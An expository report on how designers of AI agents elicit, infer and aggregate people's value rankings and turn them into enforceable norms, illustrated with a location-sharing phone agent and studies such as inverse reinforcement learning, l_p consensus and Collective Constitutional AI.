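In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested this with students at Ghent University. In a laboratory, 192 students were each shown two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. The experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, though the students did not know this. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation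 and said what they would do.

Of the students who imagined the choice, 34% said they would not press the button, compared with 16% of those who faced real mice and did not press it. The students had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas in which someone could harm one person to save several. Those who approved more strongly of such sacrifices were more likely to say they would press the button with imagined mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no association. With real mice, the ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Students who approved more of sacrifice did have fewer doubts and less discomfort about what they did.

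Critics pointed out that a significant association in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the two associations differ, and a direct test showed no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and added that their study was too small for that test. The students who faced real mice also did so a week or two after rating the dilemmas, and the delay alone could have weakened the association. On average, students thought it slightly more likely than not that the shocks were fake, although leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

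The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people as a group behave differently when a choice is real than that a person's answers are useless for predicting what that person will do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* also cites an earlier experiment, *What We Say and What We Do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012), in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. Neither experiment asked people to rank values, but both give a designer reason to check Frank's survey answers against his conduct before letting Gimli act on them.

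Designers can make questions less hypothetical by showing people photographs or videos of the situation. Doing this well requires a human moderator, which limits how many people designers can reach.

### What choices leave open

Behaviour doesn't have this problem, and phones record a great deal of it. The main technique for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a program a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the program learns to collect the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice. A variant called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also uses feedback from the person.

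Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that gives every action zero reward, for instance, makes any behaviour optimal. Researchers add requirements to choose among them, but these may not match what the person cares about.

Behaviour also reflects mistakes, which is a deeper difficulty. Suppose Frank posts his location publicly ten times. He may rank recognition above privacy, or he may value privacy and never have noticed that "public" is the default setting. Either way, we would expect an eleventh public post, so watching him longer won't show which explanation is right. In the extreme case, someone who always picks the best option by one ranking acts exactly like someone who always picks the worst option by the reverse ranking. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues cite this as a standing criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, which cannot estimate both a person's rationality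 and their values from behaviour alone.

In practice, the learner has to make an assumption about mistakes, commonly that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. This works tolerably well for accidental taps. But an unnoticed default isn't a random error, and the learner would record it as a value. A designer could test the explanation by changing the default to "friends only" and seeing whether Frank changes it back, or by asking him.

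Even with the right assumptions, Gimli would learn mainly about Frank, whose choices it sees every day, and about Harold only when he objects.

### What reasons add

Liscio and colleagues want value estimation to use people's justifications as well as their actions, since language is the main way people express values. One method they describe takes people's choices and written motivations from a survey and prioritises the values in the motivations when the two conflict. The Axies paper cites Boyd and colleagues, who found that values drawn from people's free writing, such as Facebook posts, predicted more of their real-world behaviour than values from questionnaires.

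Suppose Grace is driving to collect Frank and can choose between two routes taken from *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026). She cares about efficiency, meaning a short trip, and sustainability, meaning low fuel use. The city route is quicker but congested, and the highway is slower but uses much less fuel. Using less time and fuel is better, so both are scored as negative numbers, and scores closer to zero are better.

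| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double | Total if sustainability counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −5.8 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −4.5 |

Grace takes the highway. Her choice fits both rankings, because the highway has the better total whichever value counts double. That would remain true until efficiency counted for about 2.7 times as much as sustainability, so her agent can conclude only that she gives efficiency less weight than that.

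Suppose the agent asks why, and Grace says that getting there quickly usually matters most to her, but the city route saved too little time to justify the petrol it burned. The agent would then rank efficiency first. If she had said she was happy to arrive later to use less fuel, it would have ranked sustainability first. The agent can learn the order of the two values from her reason, but not their exact weights.

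People sometimes invent respectable reasons for a choice after making it, so the agent should look for another choice it can use to test the explanation. Suppose a faster city route opens, with an efficiency score of −1.4 and the same fuel use as before. The new route scores higher than the highway if efficiency counts double (−4.8 against −5.4), but the highway scores higher if sustainability counts double (−4.5 against −5.4). If Grace still takes the highway, her agent should doubt her explanation.

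The designer's assumptions about rankings also affect what the agent can infer from a choice. If Grace always followed her most important value and used the other only to break ties, taking the highway would prove that she put sustainability first, and the agent wouldn't need to ask. If she weighted her values instead, the same choice wouldn't prove this, because a large gain on a less important value can outweigh a small loss on a more important one. Weights also depend on units, so "twice as important" means something different when the agent measures time in minutes rather than hours.

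### Learning value systems in simulation

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have developed the route example into a general method. They take the list of values as given and treat the rest as two learning problems. The first is what each value means in practice. For each value, an alignment function scores every option by how well it serves that value, as in the efficiency and sustainability columns for Grace's routes. The researchers call these functions collectively the grounding, and they assume that everyone in the society shares it. The second problem is how much weight each person gives to each value. The weighted total of these scores ranks the options for that person.

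Most real decisions involve a series of actions, so the researchers model the environment as a set of states, such as road segments, with actions that lead from one state to the next. Each action earns a separate reward for each value. The alignment of a whole journey with a value is the sum of those rewards, and a person's total reward for an action is

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a),

where s is the state, a is the action, R₁ to Rₘ are the rewards for the m values and w₁ to wₘ are the person's weights. No weight can be negative, so the model has no place for someone who wants less of a value.

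The method learns the grounding from an expert, who compares two journeys and gives a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first serves a particular value. If the journeys have alignments A and B with that value, then y = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ). Grace's city route scores about 0.57 against the highway on efficiency, a slight advantage, and about 0.31 on sustainability. A neural network learns rewards that reproduce these numbers. The expert has to give degrees because a learner that knew only that the city route is faster couldn't work out whether the time saved makes up for the extra fuel.

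The method learns the weights with inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a guess at the weights, computes how a person with those weights would behave, and compares how often the simulated person and the real one take each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the difference and repeats.

The researchers tested both parts on simulated agents whose weights they had set. In one environment, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among seven actions in 1,200 possible states. The firefighter weighs professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving as many people as possible even at great risk. In the other, drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency on a road network of 714 segments based on part of Shanghai.

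The grounding was learned accurately. For various weightings of the values, the better of two random sequences of actions had the higher learned reward at least 98% of the time in the firefighter environment and every time in the road environment. The weights learned for firefighters were almost exact. For an agent that gave 0.2 to professionalism and 0.8 to proximity, the learned weights were 0.201 and 0.800.

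On the roads, the method reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but sometimes got their weights wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method returned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Faster roads also tended to use less fuel, so the same segments usually scored well on both efficiency and sustainability, and the routes did not show which one the driver cared about. This driver's learned weights still agreed with the true ones on which journey was better in 95% of random pairs.

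The learned weights did rank the drivers' values correctly wherever the true weights differed clearly, so they would be more useful to a designer for ranking values than for estimating how much speed a driver would give up for cleaner air. The error could also matter more if the system changed. For example, if the city introduced electric cars, speed and fuel use might no longer go together, and a model that had attributed a concern for sustainability to this driver could start to predict the wrong routes.

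These experiments test whether the method works when its assumptions are true. The simulated agents had fixed weights, added up the values exactly as the model assumes and made no systematic mistakes. The firefighters acted with some randomness, but it followed the rule that the learning algorithm assumes. The researchers also estimated the weights from each agent's complete decision rule, which no observer of a real person would have. They acknowledge that they have yet to test the method on sequences of real human decisions, and that people in a multicultural society may understand the same value differently, in which case the method would have no common grounding to learn.

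### Whether there is a ranking to find

All these methods assume that a person has a ranking before anyone tries to measure it. Many psychologists of decision making think that people often construct their preferences while answering a question or making a choice. If the same is true of values, a ranking produced by a survey or an algorithm may reflect the method as much as the person.

Some of this is compatible with value inference. If Frank puts recognition first at a competition and privacy first at home, his agent can store a separate ranking for each context. The objection is stronger when a ranking changes with something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question, because then no list of contexts will make the answers consistent.

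When people judge two versions of a problem differently, it is often hard to tell whether they have good reasons to do so or have no settled view and are taking their cue from the story. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, studied how people's judgements in trolley problems depend on the role of the person who has to act. When they moved the same problem to a more familiar setting, the effect of the role reversed. Either explanation might account for the reversal.

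Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues partly accept the objection. They say that people can often express their values only in concrete situations and that values can emerge during the process, so they make guided reflection part of the method. In their example, policymakers use an online discussion to find out what people value in COVID-19 regulations. The software infers a ranking for a participant called Amber that differs noticeably from the ranking for society as a whole, so her agent looks into why. The list of values may lack one she cares about, the software may have misread what she did, or she may disagree that she differs from everyone else. The agent can show Amber which values it found in her arguments and ask why she voted for a particular proposal. She can also discuss the results with other people and ask for changes to the list or the method.

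Reflection of this kind would catch many errors, including the unnoticed default on Frank's phone. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since Amber may construct her values in conversation with her agent just as she would in a survey, and the agent might steer her. In the example, the agent investigates because Amber differs from the majority. If agents questioned only people with unusual rankings, they would repeatedly invite those people to reconsider and never ask the majority for reasons. Questioning a random sample of participants as well would reduce the pressure on the minority.

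The 2023 paper is a proposal and reports no trial of guided reflection. It doesn't settle when to stop, but it suggests borrowing from qualitative researchers, who stop interviewing when further interviews add little. A designer could apply a similar test to one person by asking about the same choice on different days and in different words. If the ranking stays the same, it is a reasonable basis for action, even if Amber first put it into words while talking to her agent. If Frank puts recognition first on Monday and privacy first on Tuesday, and only the question has changed, Gimli should treat his ranking as unsettled and ask him before posting.

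## Combining conflicting value rankings

Suppose Frank, Grace and Harold each have a settled ranking of values, and a designer has to write one set of norms for all three. Aggregation combines several people's value systems into one, or a few, that represent the group. Choosing an aggregation method means taking an ethical position, because methods differ in how much influence they give a person with unusual values.

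### One formula, many postures

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, reduce this choice to a single number, p. They look for the consensus that lies closest to everyone's value systems, and p determines what "closest" means. The consensus is the one that minimises

U_p = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |Rᵢ[j] − Rₛ[j]|ᵖ ]^(1/p),

where Rᵢ[j] is the position or score that person i gives to value j, Rₛ[j] is the group's position or score for that value, and wᵢ is person i's influence. Mathematicians call this kind of fitting l_p-regression.

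The formula raises each person's gap from the consensus to the power p. A gap of 0.7 counts 7 times as much as a gap of 0.1 when p is 1, 49 times as much when p is 2, and about 282 million times as much when p is 10. As p grows, the largest gap eventually outweighs all the others combined. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total of everyone's gaps, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the largest gap. In this report's terms, p = ∞ is a form of maximin, with the person furthest from the consensus as the worst-off. Earlier researchers could solve the problem only at these two extremes, but Lera-Leri and colleagues use an algorithm that works for any p.

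Suppose Harold and four students have to agree on how their phones should treat group photographs, and only privacy and recognition matter. Each person gives these two values weights that add up to 1, so the weight on privacy is enough to describe that person's whole value system. The students give privacy 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and Harold gives it 0.9.

| p | Consensus weight on privacy | Average gap | Largest gap | Consensus if Harold reports 1.0 |
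|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 (mean) | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| ∞ (midpoint of the extremes) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

At p = 1, the result would be the same without Harold. At p = ∞, he and the student at 0.1 alone determine the result. If a hundred more students joined, all with a weight of 0.2, the mean would fall to 0.21, but the midpoint would stay at 0.50. The influence weights wᵢ also drop out of the formula at p = ∞, so a designer can't use them to restore the majority's influence.

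Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, give an example where a high p is useful. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, a proposal to replace stairs with ramps matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. The proposal may lose even if everyone who needs a ramp votes. A high p makes it more likely to win because it gives extra influence to people whose values are far from the majority's. They would use p = 1 where people's values are fairly similar, or where a small group wants only to sabotage the process.

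That last case points to a weakness in calling p = ∞ a rule for the worst-off. The formula measures how far someone's values are from the consensus, not how badly the outcome treats them. It can protect a rich eccentric while giving no protection to a poor resident whose values are ordinary. Harold has a claim to extra weight because a public photograph exposes him, and that claim would be just as strong if all four students shared his ranking.

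### Exaggeration

A rule that protects outliers also rewards people for exaggerating how far their views are from everyone else's. The last column of the table shows what Harold gains by overstating his concern for privacy, which has a true weight of 0.9. At p = ∞, reporting 1.0 moves the consensus from 0.50 to 0.55, closer to what he wants and further from what the students want. He gains a little at p = 2 and nothing at p = 1.

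The student at 0.1 can retaliate by reporting 0, which brings the midpoint back to 0.50. Once one person reports 0 and another reports 1, the midpoint is always 0.50, so the consensus carries no information about what anyone values.

The median resists this. Harold is already above it, so reporting an even higher weight changes nothing. The student at 0.1 could move it only by reporting a weight above 0.2, which would push it further from the student's own weight. This protection depends on each person wanting the consensus as close as possible to their true weight, and on the group settling only one number. Suppose three people each give 0.6 to a different one of three values and 0.2 to each of the other two. The median weight for every value is 0.2, so the medians add up to only 0.6. The designer would have to rescale them to add up to 1, and rescaled medians are no longer guaranteed to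 resist misreporting.

Inferring values from behavior discourages exaggeration, because Harold would have to refuse photographs he was happy to appear in. A small exaggeration may also have no effect on what the phones do. If Gimli posts publicly whenever the group's privacy weight is below 0.4, the shift from 0.34 to 0.36 at p = 2 changes nothing.

### Thirty-four countries and one Dutch municipality

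Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their method on the European Values Study, a large survey of public attitudes, treating each of 34 countries as one individual. They considered two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They measured the strength of each country's preference for religiosity by the share of people who called religion important in their lives. Georgia scored 0.94, Germany 0.36 and Czechia 0.22. A consensus above 0.5 ranks religiosity ahead of permissiveness, and the order reverses below 0.5.

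| p | Every country has equal influence | Influence proportional to population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the same survey answers produce a European ranking that puts permissiveness first at p = 2 and religiosity first at p = 3. At p = ∞ population makes no difference. The value of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia and Czechia, and Germany, France and Great Britain have no effect on it.

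The method also combines people's views, scored from −1 to 1, of what each value implies for particular actions. With population weights, the consensus judgement of non-religious Europeans on parenthood by homosexual couples changed from mild approval (0.187) at p = 1 to slight disapproval (−0.077) at p = ∞. The choice of p can therefore reverse a judgement about an action as well as a ranking of values.

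Lera-Leri and colleagues present these numbers as a simplified example, and they illustrate the method better than they describe Europe. Nobody in the survey had to choose between religiosity and permissiveness, and a person can consider religion important and still accept divorce. Treating each country as an individual also means that the method protects countries with unusual values, but not people who disagree with most of their country. At p = ∞, Georgia moves the result for the whole continent towards religiosity, while the 6% of Georgians on the other side of the question are not represented separately.

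The second test used data from 795 residents in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation, who each divided 100 points among six policies. An earlier method had turned each resident's answers into a ranking of five values: cost-effectiveness, preserving nature and the landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness came first, nature came second, and the other three values tied for third.

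At p = ∞ all five values tied, so the result would not have helped a council decide which value to put first. They tied because each value was ranked first by at least one of the 795 people and last by at least one other, which put its midpoint at third place. By the formula's measure, the tie was still a good compromise. The largest gap between a resident and the consensus fell from three places to two, and the average gap rose by only 8%.

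The effect of a given p also depends on the data. In the energy rankings, the consensus was closer to the egalitarian result than to the utilitarian one from about p = 3, while for the countries it crossed that midpoint between 2 and 3. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus moves as p rises before they choose a value. That is sensible, but it also lets an official see which p produces the answer they already favoured. A council could avoid suspicion of this by stating its posture before collecting any rankings, or by publishing the results for several values of p and defending its choice.

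### When a consensus represents nobody

If two students give privacy a weight of 0.1 and two give it 0.9, both the mean and the midpoint are 0.5, a weight none of them chose. A norm halfway between the two positions might be a fair compromise, or it might be useless to everyone. For example, blurring half the faces in a photograph satisfies neither the people who want their faces shown nor those who want them hidden.

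People can also agree on a ranking and mean opposite things by it. Abia and colleagues imagine two people who both put security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. The consensus also ranks security first, but its position on whether carrying a gun promotes security falls somewhere between theirs. A policy based on that consensus would match neither person's idea of security.

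Lera-Leri and colleagues found a similar result when they combined Súdwest-Fryslân residents' views of which values were relevant to which policy. The most common link, made by 45.2% of residents, was between leadership and the option in which the municipality takes charge. Because no link was made by half of the residents, the p = 1 consensus was that no value was relevant to any policy. At p = ∞, the consensus was that every value was half relevant to every policy.

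Abia and colleagues suggest several remedies. Designers can refuse to combine a value when people interpret it too differently, and accept an incomplete consensus. They can revise the list of values by splitting "security" into "public security" and "private security", so that people have the same understanding of what they are ranking. Or they can look for several consensuses instead of one.

### Looking for groups

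*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) takes the last approach. It describes a society by one shared understanding of what each value means, a small number of value systems, and an assignment of each person to one of those systems.

There is a trade-off between representativeness and conciseness. Representativeness is the average share of a person's choices that their group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups would disagree. Giving each person their own group would maximize representativeness, but some groups would then be almost identical, so conciseness would be low. The researchers look for a solution with high conciseness and few wrong predictions.

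The algorithm starts with a guess at each group's weights. It assigns every person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its new members, and repeats these two steps. Because this can settle on a poor solution, an outer loop maintains several candidate solutions, occasionally adds or removes a group at random, and keeps the changes that help.

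The data covered 3,492 choices by 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose nine times between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that these choices reflected the values of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A single value system for all travellers, with almost all the weight on comfort, predicted 80.7% of the average traveller's choices. Dividing the travellers into three groups, each with its own value system, raised this to 84.5%.

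| Group | Approximate size | Main weights | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The algorithm had no data on why people were travelling, yet the groups differed in plausible ways. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% overall.

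This is some evidence that the groups are real, but the case for exactly three is weak. The algorithm always used as many groups as the researchers allowed, so they had to choose the number themselves. Two groups scored best on their own index, but they preferred three because using two groups was hardly better than using one. The weight on comfort may also be too high. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes but longer waits than the other, and the researchers let the fitting of the model determine which counted as more comfortable.

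A further comparison suggests that the travellers disagree less than they seemed to. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues dropped the requirement that the model's scores keep the meanings of the three values, a single model for all travellers matched about 96% of choices. A model this flexible may have memorised some of them, but part of the single value system's error probably came from the restriction to a weighted sum of three simple values rather than from differences between people. The less restricted model had a serious drawback because its scores for time, cost and comfort no longer measured those things. A designer could use it to predict travellers' choices but could not tell travellers which values it had attributed to them.

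Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to sequences of actions. It also learns how an agent should behave on behalf of each group, and it keeps asking people to compare new courses of action as it learns. The researchers tested it only on 15 simulated firefighters, who weighed professionalism against saving lives at any risk, and 28 simulated drivers, who weighed reaching their destination, safety and comfort.

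The new method predicted 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8% of the drivers', compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for an existing method that does not look for groups while it learns. The new method found four or five groups of firefighters where the researchers had built in five value systems, and four to six groups of drivers where they had built in fourteen. Some pairs of groups had different weights but led to the same behaviour. The researchers also want to reduce the number of questions the method requires, which matters more with people than with simulated agents because people get tired of answering.

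Finding groups solves the problem when each group can have its own arrangement. For example, a railway app can suggest cheap routes to some passengers and fast ones to others. Harold and the students must share one norm for the same photograph, so grouping them only postpones the decision. Grouping can also change the result. If the four students form one group with a mean weight of 0.2 and Harold forms another with 0.9, giving the groups equal influence produces 0.55, while giving each person equal influence produces 0.34. Whoever sets the group boundaries and decides how much each group counts is therefore choosing a posture again.

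### What social choice theory rules out

Economists studied how to combine rankings long before anyone applied the idea to software. Suppose Harold ranks privacy first, then security, then recognition. Grace's order is security, recognition, privacy, and Frank's is recognition, privacy, security. Two of the three prefer privacy to security, two prefer security to recognition, and two prefer recognition to privacy. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, and no value ranks first.

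Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three conditions: the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, its ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and no single person dictates the result.

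A designer who uses the l_p method gives up one of these conditions, and which one depends on how they record people's preferences. Suppose they record each value's position in people's rankings and take the mean. Three people rank privacy first, security second and recognition third, and two rank security first, recognition second and privacy third. Security has the best average position, 1.6 against 1.8 for privacy. If the designer removes recognition from the list, privacy wins by 1.4 to 1.6, although nobody has changed their mind about privacy and security. The earlier step of listing the values therefore matters more than it looks, since someone could change the winner by adding a value that has no chance of winning.

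The designer can instead record each pair of values separately, as Lera-Leri and colleagues did for the countries. The comparison of privacy with security then no longer depends on recognition, but the averages for Harold, Grace and Frank produce the same circle again. The European test could not produce a circle because it had only two values.

Arrow's theorem depends on its assumptions, and designers can often relax one. It applies to methods that must work for every possible set of rankings, but people in a real group may disagree in more orderly ways. If all their views fall on one line, from least to most private, majority preferences do not form a cycle. The theorem also assumes that rankings are the only information available. Abia and colleagues point to Amartya Sen's later work, which allows for strengths of preference and comparisons between people. Weights such as Harold's 0.9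 supply this information, provided that his 0.9 and a student's 0.9 mean the same thing. A designer can also accept an incomplete group ranking, as Korinek and Balwit do when they ask AI systems to respect only the part on which people agree.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about misreporting preferences. If people may hold any ranking and a rule always selects one winner from three or more possible ones without using chance, then either one person always decides or there are situations in which somebody can gain by lying. The theorem does not cover the median, because the median applies where preferences lie along a line. Nor does it establish that such situations are common or that people would recognise one.

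Abia and colleagues criticise Lera-Leri and colleagues for not establishing which of these formal properties their method has when it combines whole value systems. Existing proofs cover only special cases. Abia and colleagues also question whether the consensus should be the value system closest to the individual ones, because a group wants good decisions and two value systems that look far apart may recommend the same action. They propose choosing the consensus whose recommendations differ least from those of the individual value systems. This would suit a system with few possible actions, such as Gimli's four ways of sharing, because it requires comparing recommendations for each action. They have not yet built or tested such a method.

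### Negotiating whole specifications

When a formula combines Harold's and Grace's value rankings, Harold has no chance to refuse the result. He can turn down any offer if they instead negotiate by exchanging whole specifications, as Murukannaiah and colleagues propose, and no one then has to merge their values into a common ranking.

Offering people whole specifications lets them give way on one issue in return for another. Suppose Grace and Harold still have to settle whether Gimli tells Grace who is with Frank, and whether her phone keeps the messages or deletes them after an hour. Grace would gain 6 points from getting names and 2 from keeping messages. Harold would gain 3 from withholding names and 7 from deletion.

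| Specification | Grace | Harold |
|---|---|---|
| Names, messages kept | 8 | 0 |
| Names, messages deleted | 6 | 7 |
| No names, messages kept | 2 | 3 |
| No names, messages deleted | 0 | 10 |

If they settled the questions one at a time and each won one, they could end up withholding names and keeping messages, which is worse for both than the reverse. They can find the better combination by comparing whole specifications. Agreeing on a privacy weight of 0.5 would not have revealed it, because the weight doesn't indicate which intrusion bothers Harold.

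Aydoğan, Kafali and colleagues built a software negotiator of this kind in *Nova* (2021). It proposes changes to a set of norms according to the values it represents, such as patient safety or privacy. In an experiment with human negotiators, it reached better agreements, and did so faster, than a simpler negotiating strategy. Negotiating with one person is easier than negotiating among a hospital's patients, nurses, physicians and managers. The number of possible specifications also grows quickly with the number of norms. If the parties can include or leave out each of ten norms, there are 1,024 possible specifications.

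Negotiation also has a posture, though an unstated one. The party that loses least when talks fail can hold out for more. Harold can stop meeting Frank, but a jobseeker can't easily stop using the public employment service. Negotiators can also bluff, for example by pretending to care about a point they intend to concede. People who don't take part receive no offers, so a patient who is absent depends on somebody else to reject a bad specification.

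Group discussion is another alternative. Abia and colleagues note that people who deliberate can find compromises voluntarily and raise arguments nobody had considered. But unlike a formula, a discussion may produce different answers from the same inputs. Discussion is also slow, and it can go wrong when members suppress their doubts to keep the group unanimous or push one another towards extremes.

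### Attempts with real stakeholders

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, is the best-known early attempt to build several stakeholders' judgements into a working algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organisations that distribute it. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but sending it to poorer areas may do more good.

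Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each helped build models of their own judgement, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. When a donation arrived, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings with the Borda count, which awards points for each position. When everyone has the same influence, this gives the same order as the mean position (p = 2), so it has the weakness described above that adding a recipient can change which of two others ranks higher. Participants felt that their models represented them, and the researchers reported a fairer distribution of food. Few people took part, so the results show that the process can work in one organisation but are weaker evidence that it would work in a large public system.

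The AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried a different approach in *Collective Constitutional AI*, carried out in 2023 and published in full in 2024. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot using Polis, an online platform that sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. To find statements with support across groups, Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement that 90% of one group and 20% of the other accept scores 0.18, while one that 60% of each accepts scores 0.36. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. On a test covering nine social dimensions, it showed less bias than a model trained on principles the company had written, and it performed about as well on language and mathematics.

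In the Pittsburgh project, participants' models vote on each delivery, so a disagreement between donors and recipients affects where the food goes that day. In the other project, Americans voted once on general principles, and the developers' training process determined what those principles meant in a particular conversation. Selecting for agreement across groups also left out the statements that divided people, which are the ones designers most need a way to handle.

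In 2025, OpenAI sought public input after it had already written its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions, compared their rankings with the document, and revised some passages where the two differed. This is a useful check on a developer's assumptions, but the company still decided which disagreements justified a change.

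All these projects collected views only from people who took part. Participatory budgets have the same problem on a larger scale. Abia and colleagues report that 137,622 people, about 6.5% of the city's population, took part in Paris's 2023 participatory budget, and that in some studies participants were wealthier than other residents. They cite work by Serramia and colleagues, who combined participants' votes with a value system representing the whole society and found budgets that largely satisfied both participants and non-participants. This method requires measuring the values of residents who didn't vote, and they may ignore a survey about their values too.

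## Writing norms that people and agents can be held to

Suppose Frank, Grace and Harold all agree that Harold's privacy matters more than Frank's pleasure. Gimli still couldn't act on this, and Harold couldn't hold Frank to it. A ranking of values doesn't specify who has to do what, so someone has to turn it into norms.

### From a value to a norm

A designer can start by asking which actions would serve or damage a value, who could take them, who could complain, and in what circumstances. Chopra and Singh use driverless cars as an example. To protect privacy, the owner authorises the manufacturer to record how the car operates, but the manufacturer may not share the records with third parties without consent. To protect safety, the regulator forbids the owner to use a car without a certificate of roadworthiness. The same value could support many other norms, and comparing them is a separate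 problem.

In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh gives every norm the same five parts. He developed this form for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which laboratories, universities, teachers and members of the public share instruments and data. He expected nearly all of the project's original technology to become obsolete during those thirty years, so the rules had to describe what participants owed one another rather than how particular software worked.

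| Part | Frank's commitment | Harold's prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: the party the norm binds | Frank | Frank |
| Object: the party who can expect it to be kept | Grace | Harold |
| Context: the organisation or group in which it holds | Gimli's users | Gimli's users |
| Antecedent: the condition under which it applies | Frank is away from home | Harold is with Frank |
| Consequent: the required or forbidden result | Frank shares his location with Grace | Frank shares his location publicly |

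Norms need careful wording. Ajmeri and colleagues describe Harold's norm as a ban on sharing Harold's location publicly. But Gimli shares Frank's location, so a program that applied the ban literally might allow it. The version in the table adds the condition under which Frank's location reveals Harold's. It still wouldn't stop Frank from posting an hour later that he had just left Harold in Times Square.

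Singh determines the status of a norm by checking whether its condition holds and whether its result has occurred.

| Condition holds | Result occurs | Commitment | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither | Neither |
| No | Yes | Satisfied | Neither |
| Yes | No | Violated | Satisfied |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfied | Violated |

When Frank is alone at the mathematics competition, the condition for Harold's prohibition doesn't hold, so Frank can post publicly without violating it. In Times Square, he can satisfy both the commitment and the prohibition by sharing only with Grace. If he posts publicly and Grace sees the post, he satisfies the commitment but violates the prohibition.

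The table applies when a norm ends, either because a party ends it or because time runs out. Suppose Frank goes to Times Square, tells Grace nothing and comes home, and the commitment ends that evening. He is no longer away and never shared his location, so the first row applies and he has not violated the commitment. The designer can prevent this by using a condition that stays true once it has been met, such as Frank having left home at three o'clock, and adding a deadline, such as fifteen minutes later.

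Singh describes three other types of norm. An authorisation permits an action under a condition, so a scientist allowed to use an instrument between seven and nine in the evening violates the authorisation by using it at ten. A sanction sets out how one party will respond to another's conduct, for example by giving a bad rating to a borrower who tampers with an instrument. A power lets someone change the norms, usually just by declaring the change.

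Having a power is different from having permission to use it. In Singh's example, a system administrator can admit new members by creating accounts but must not do so without approval from the membership department. If she creates an account without approval, the person still becomes a member, although the organisation may later revoke the account and sanction her. A specification that recorded only what the software allowed would not show that she had done anything wrong.

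### Preventing a breach or responding to it

The designer also has to decide whether the software should enforce a norm by making a breach impossible. For the ocean project, Singh's answer depends on whether the software can control the action. Inside the system, it blocks any unauthorised action. Outside, it can't control how a borrower uses an instrument on their own boat or stop them publishing data on their own website, so the designer writes a prohibition with a sanction. Gimli has the same limit, because it could remove the public option whenever Harold is present, but Frank could open another app.

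Prevention is most attractive when the harm is irreversible. Punishing Frank won't make strangers forget where Harold is. Sanctions also require someone to notice the breach, identify who was responsible and take away something the offender values. Cancelling an account means little to someone who can open another under a new name. Researchers are still testing how far penalties deter agents built on language models.

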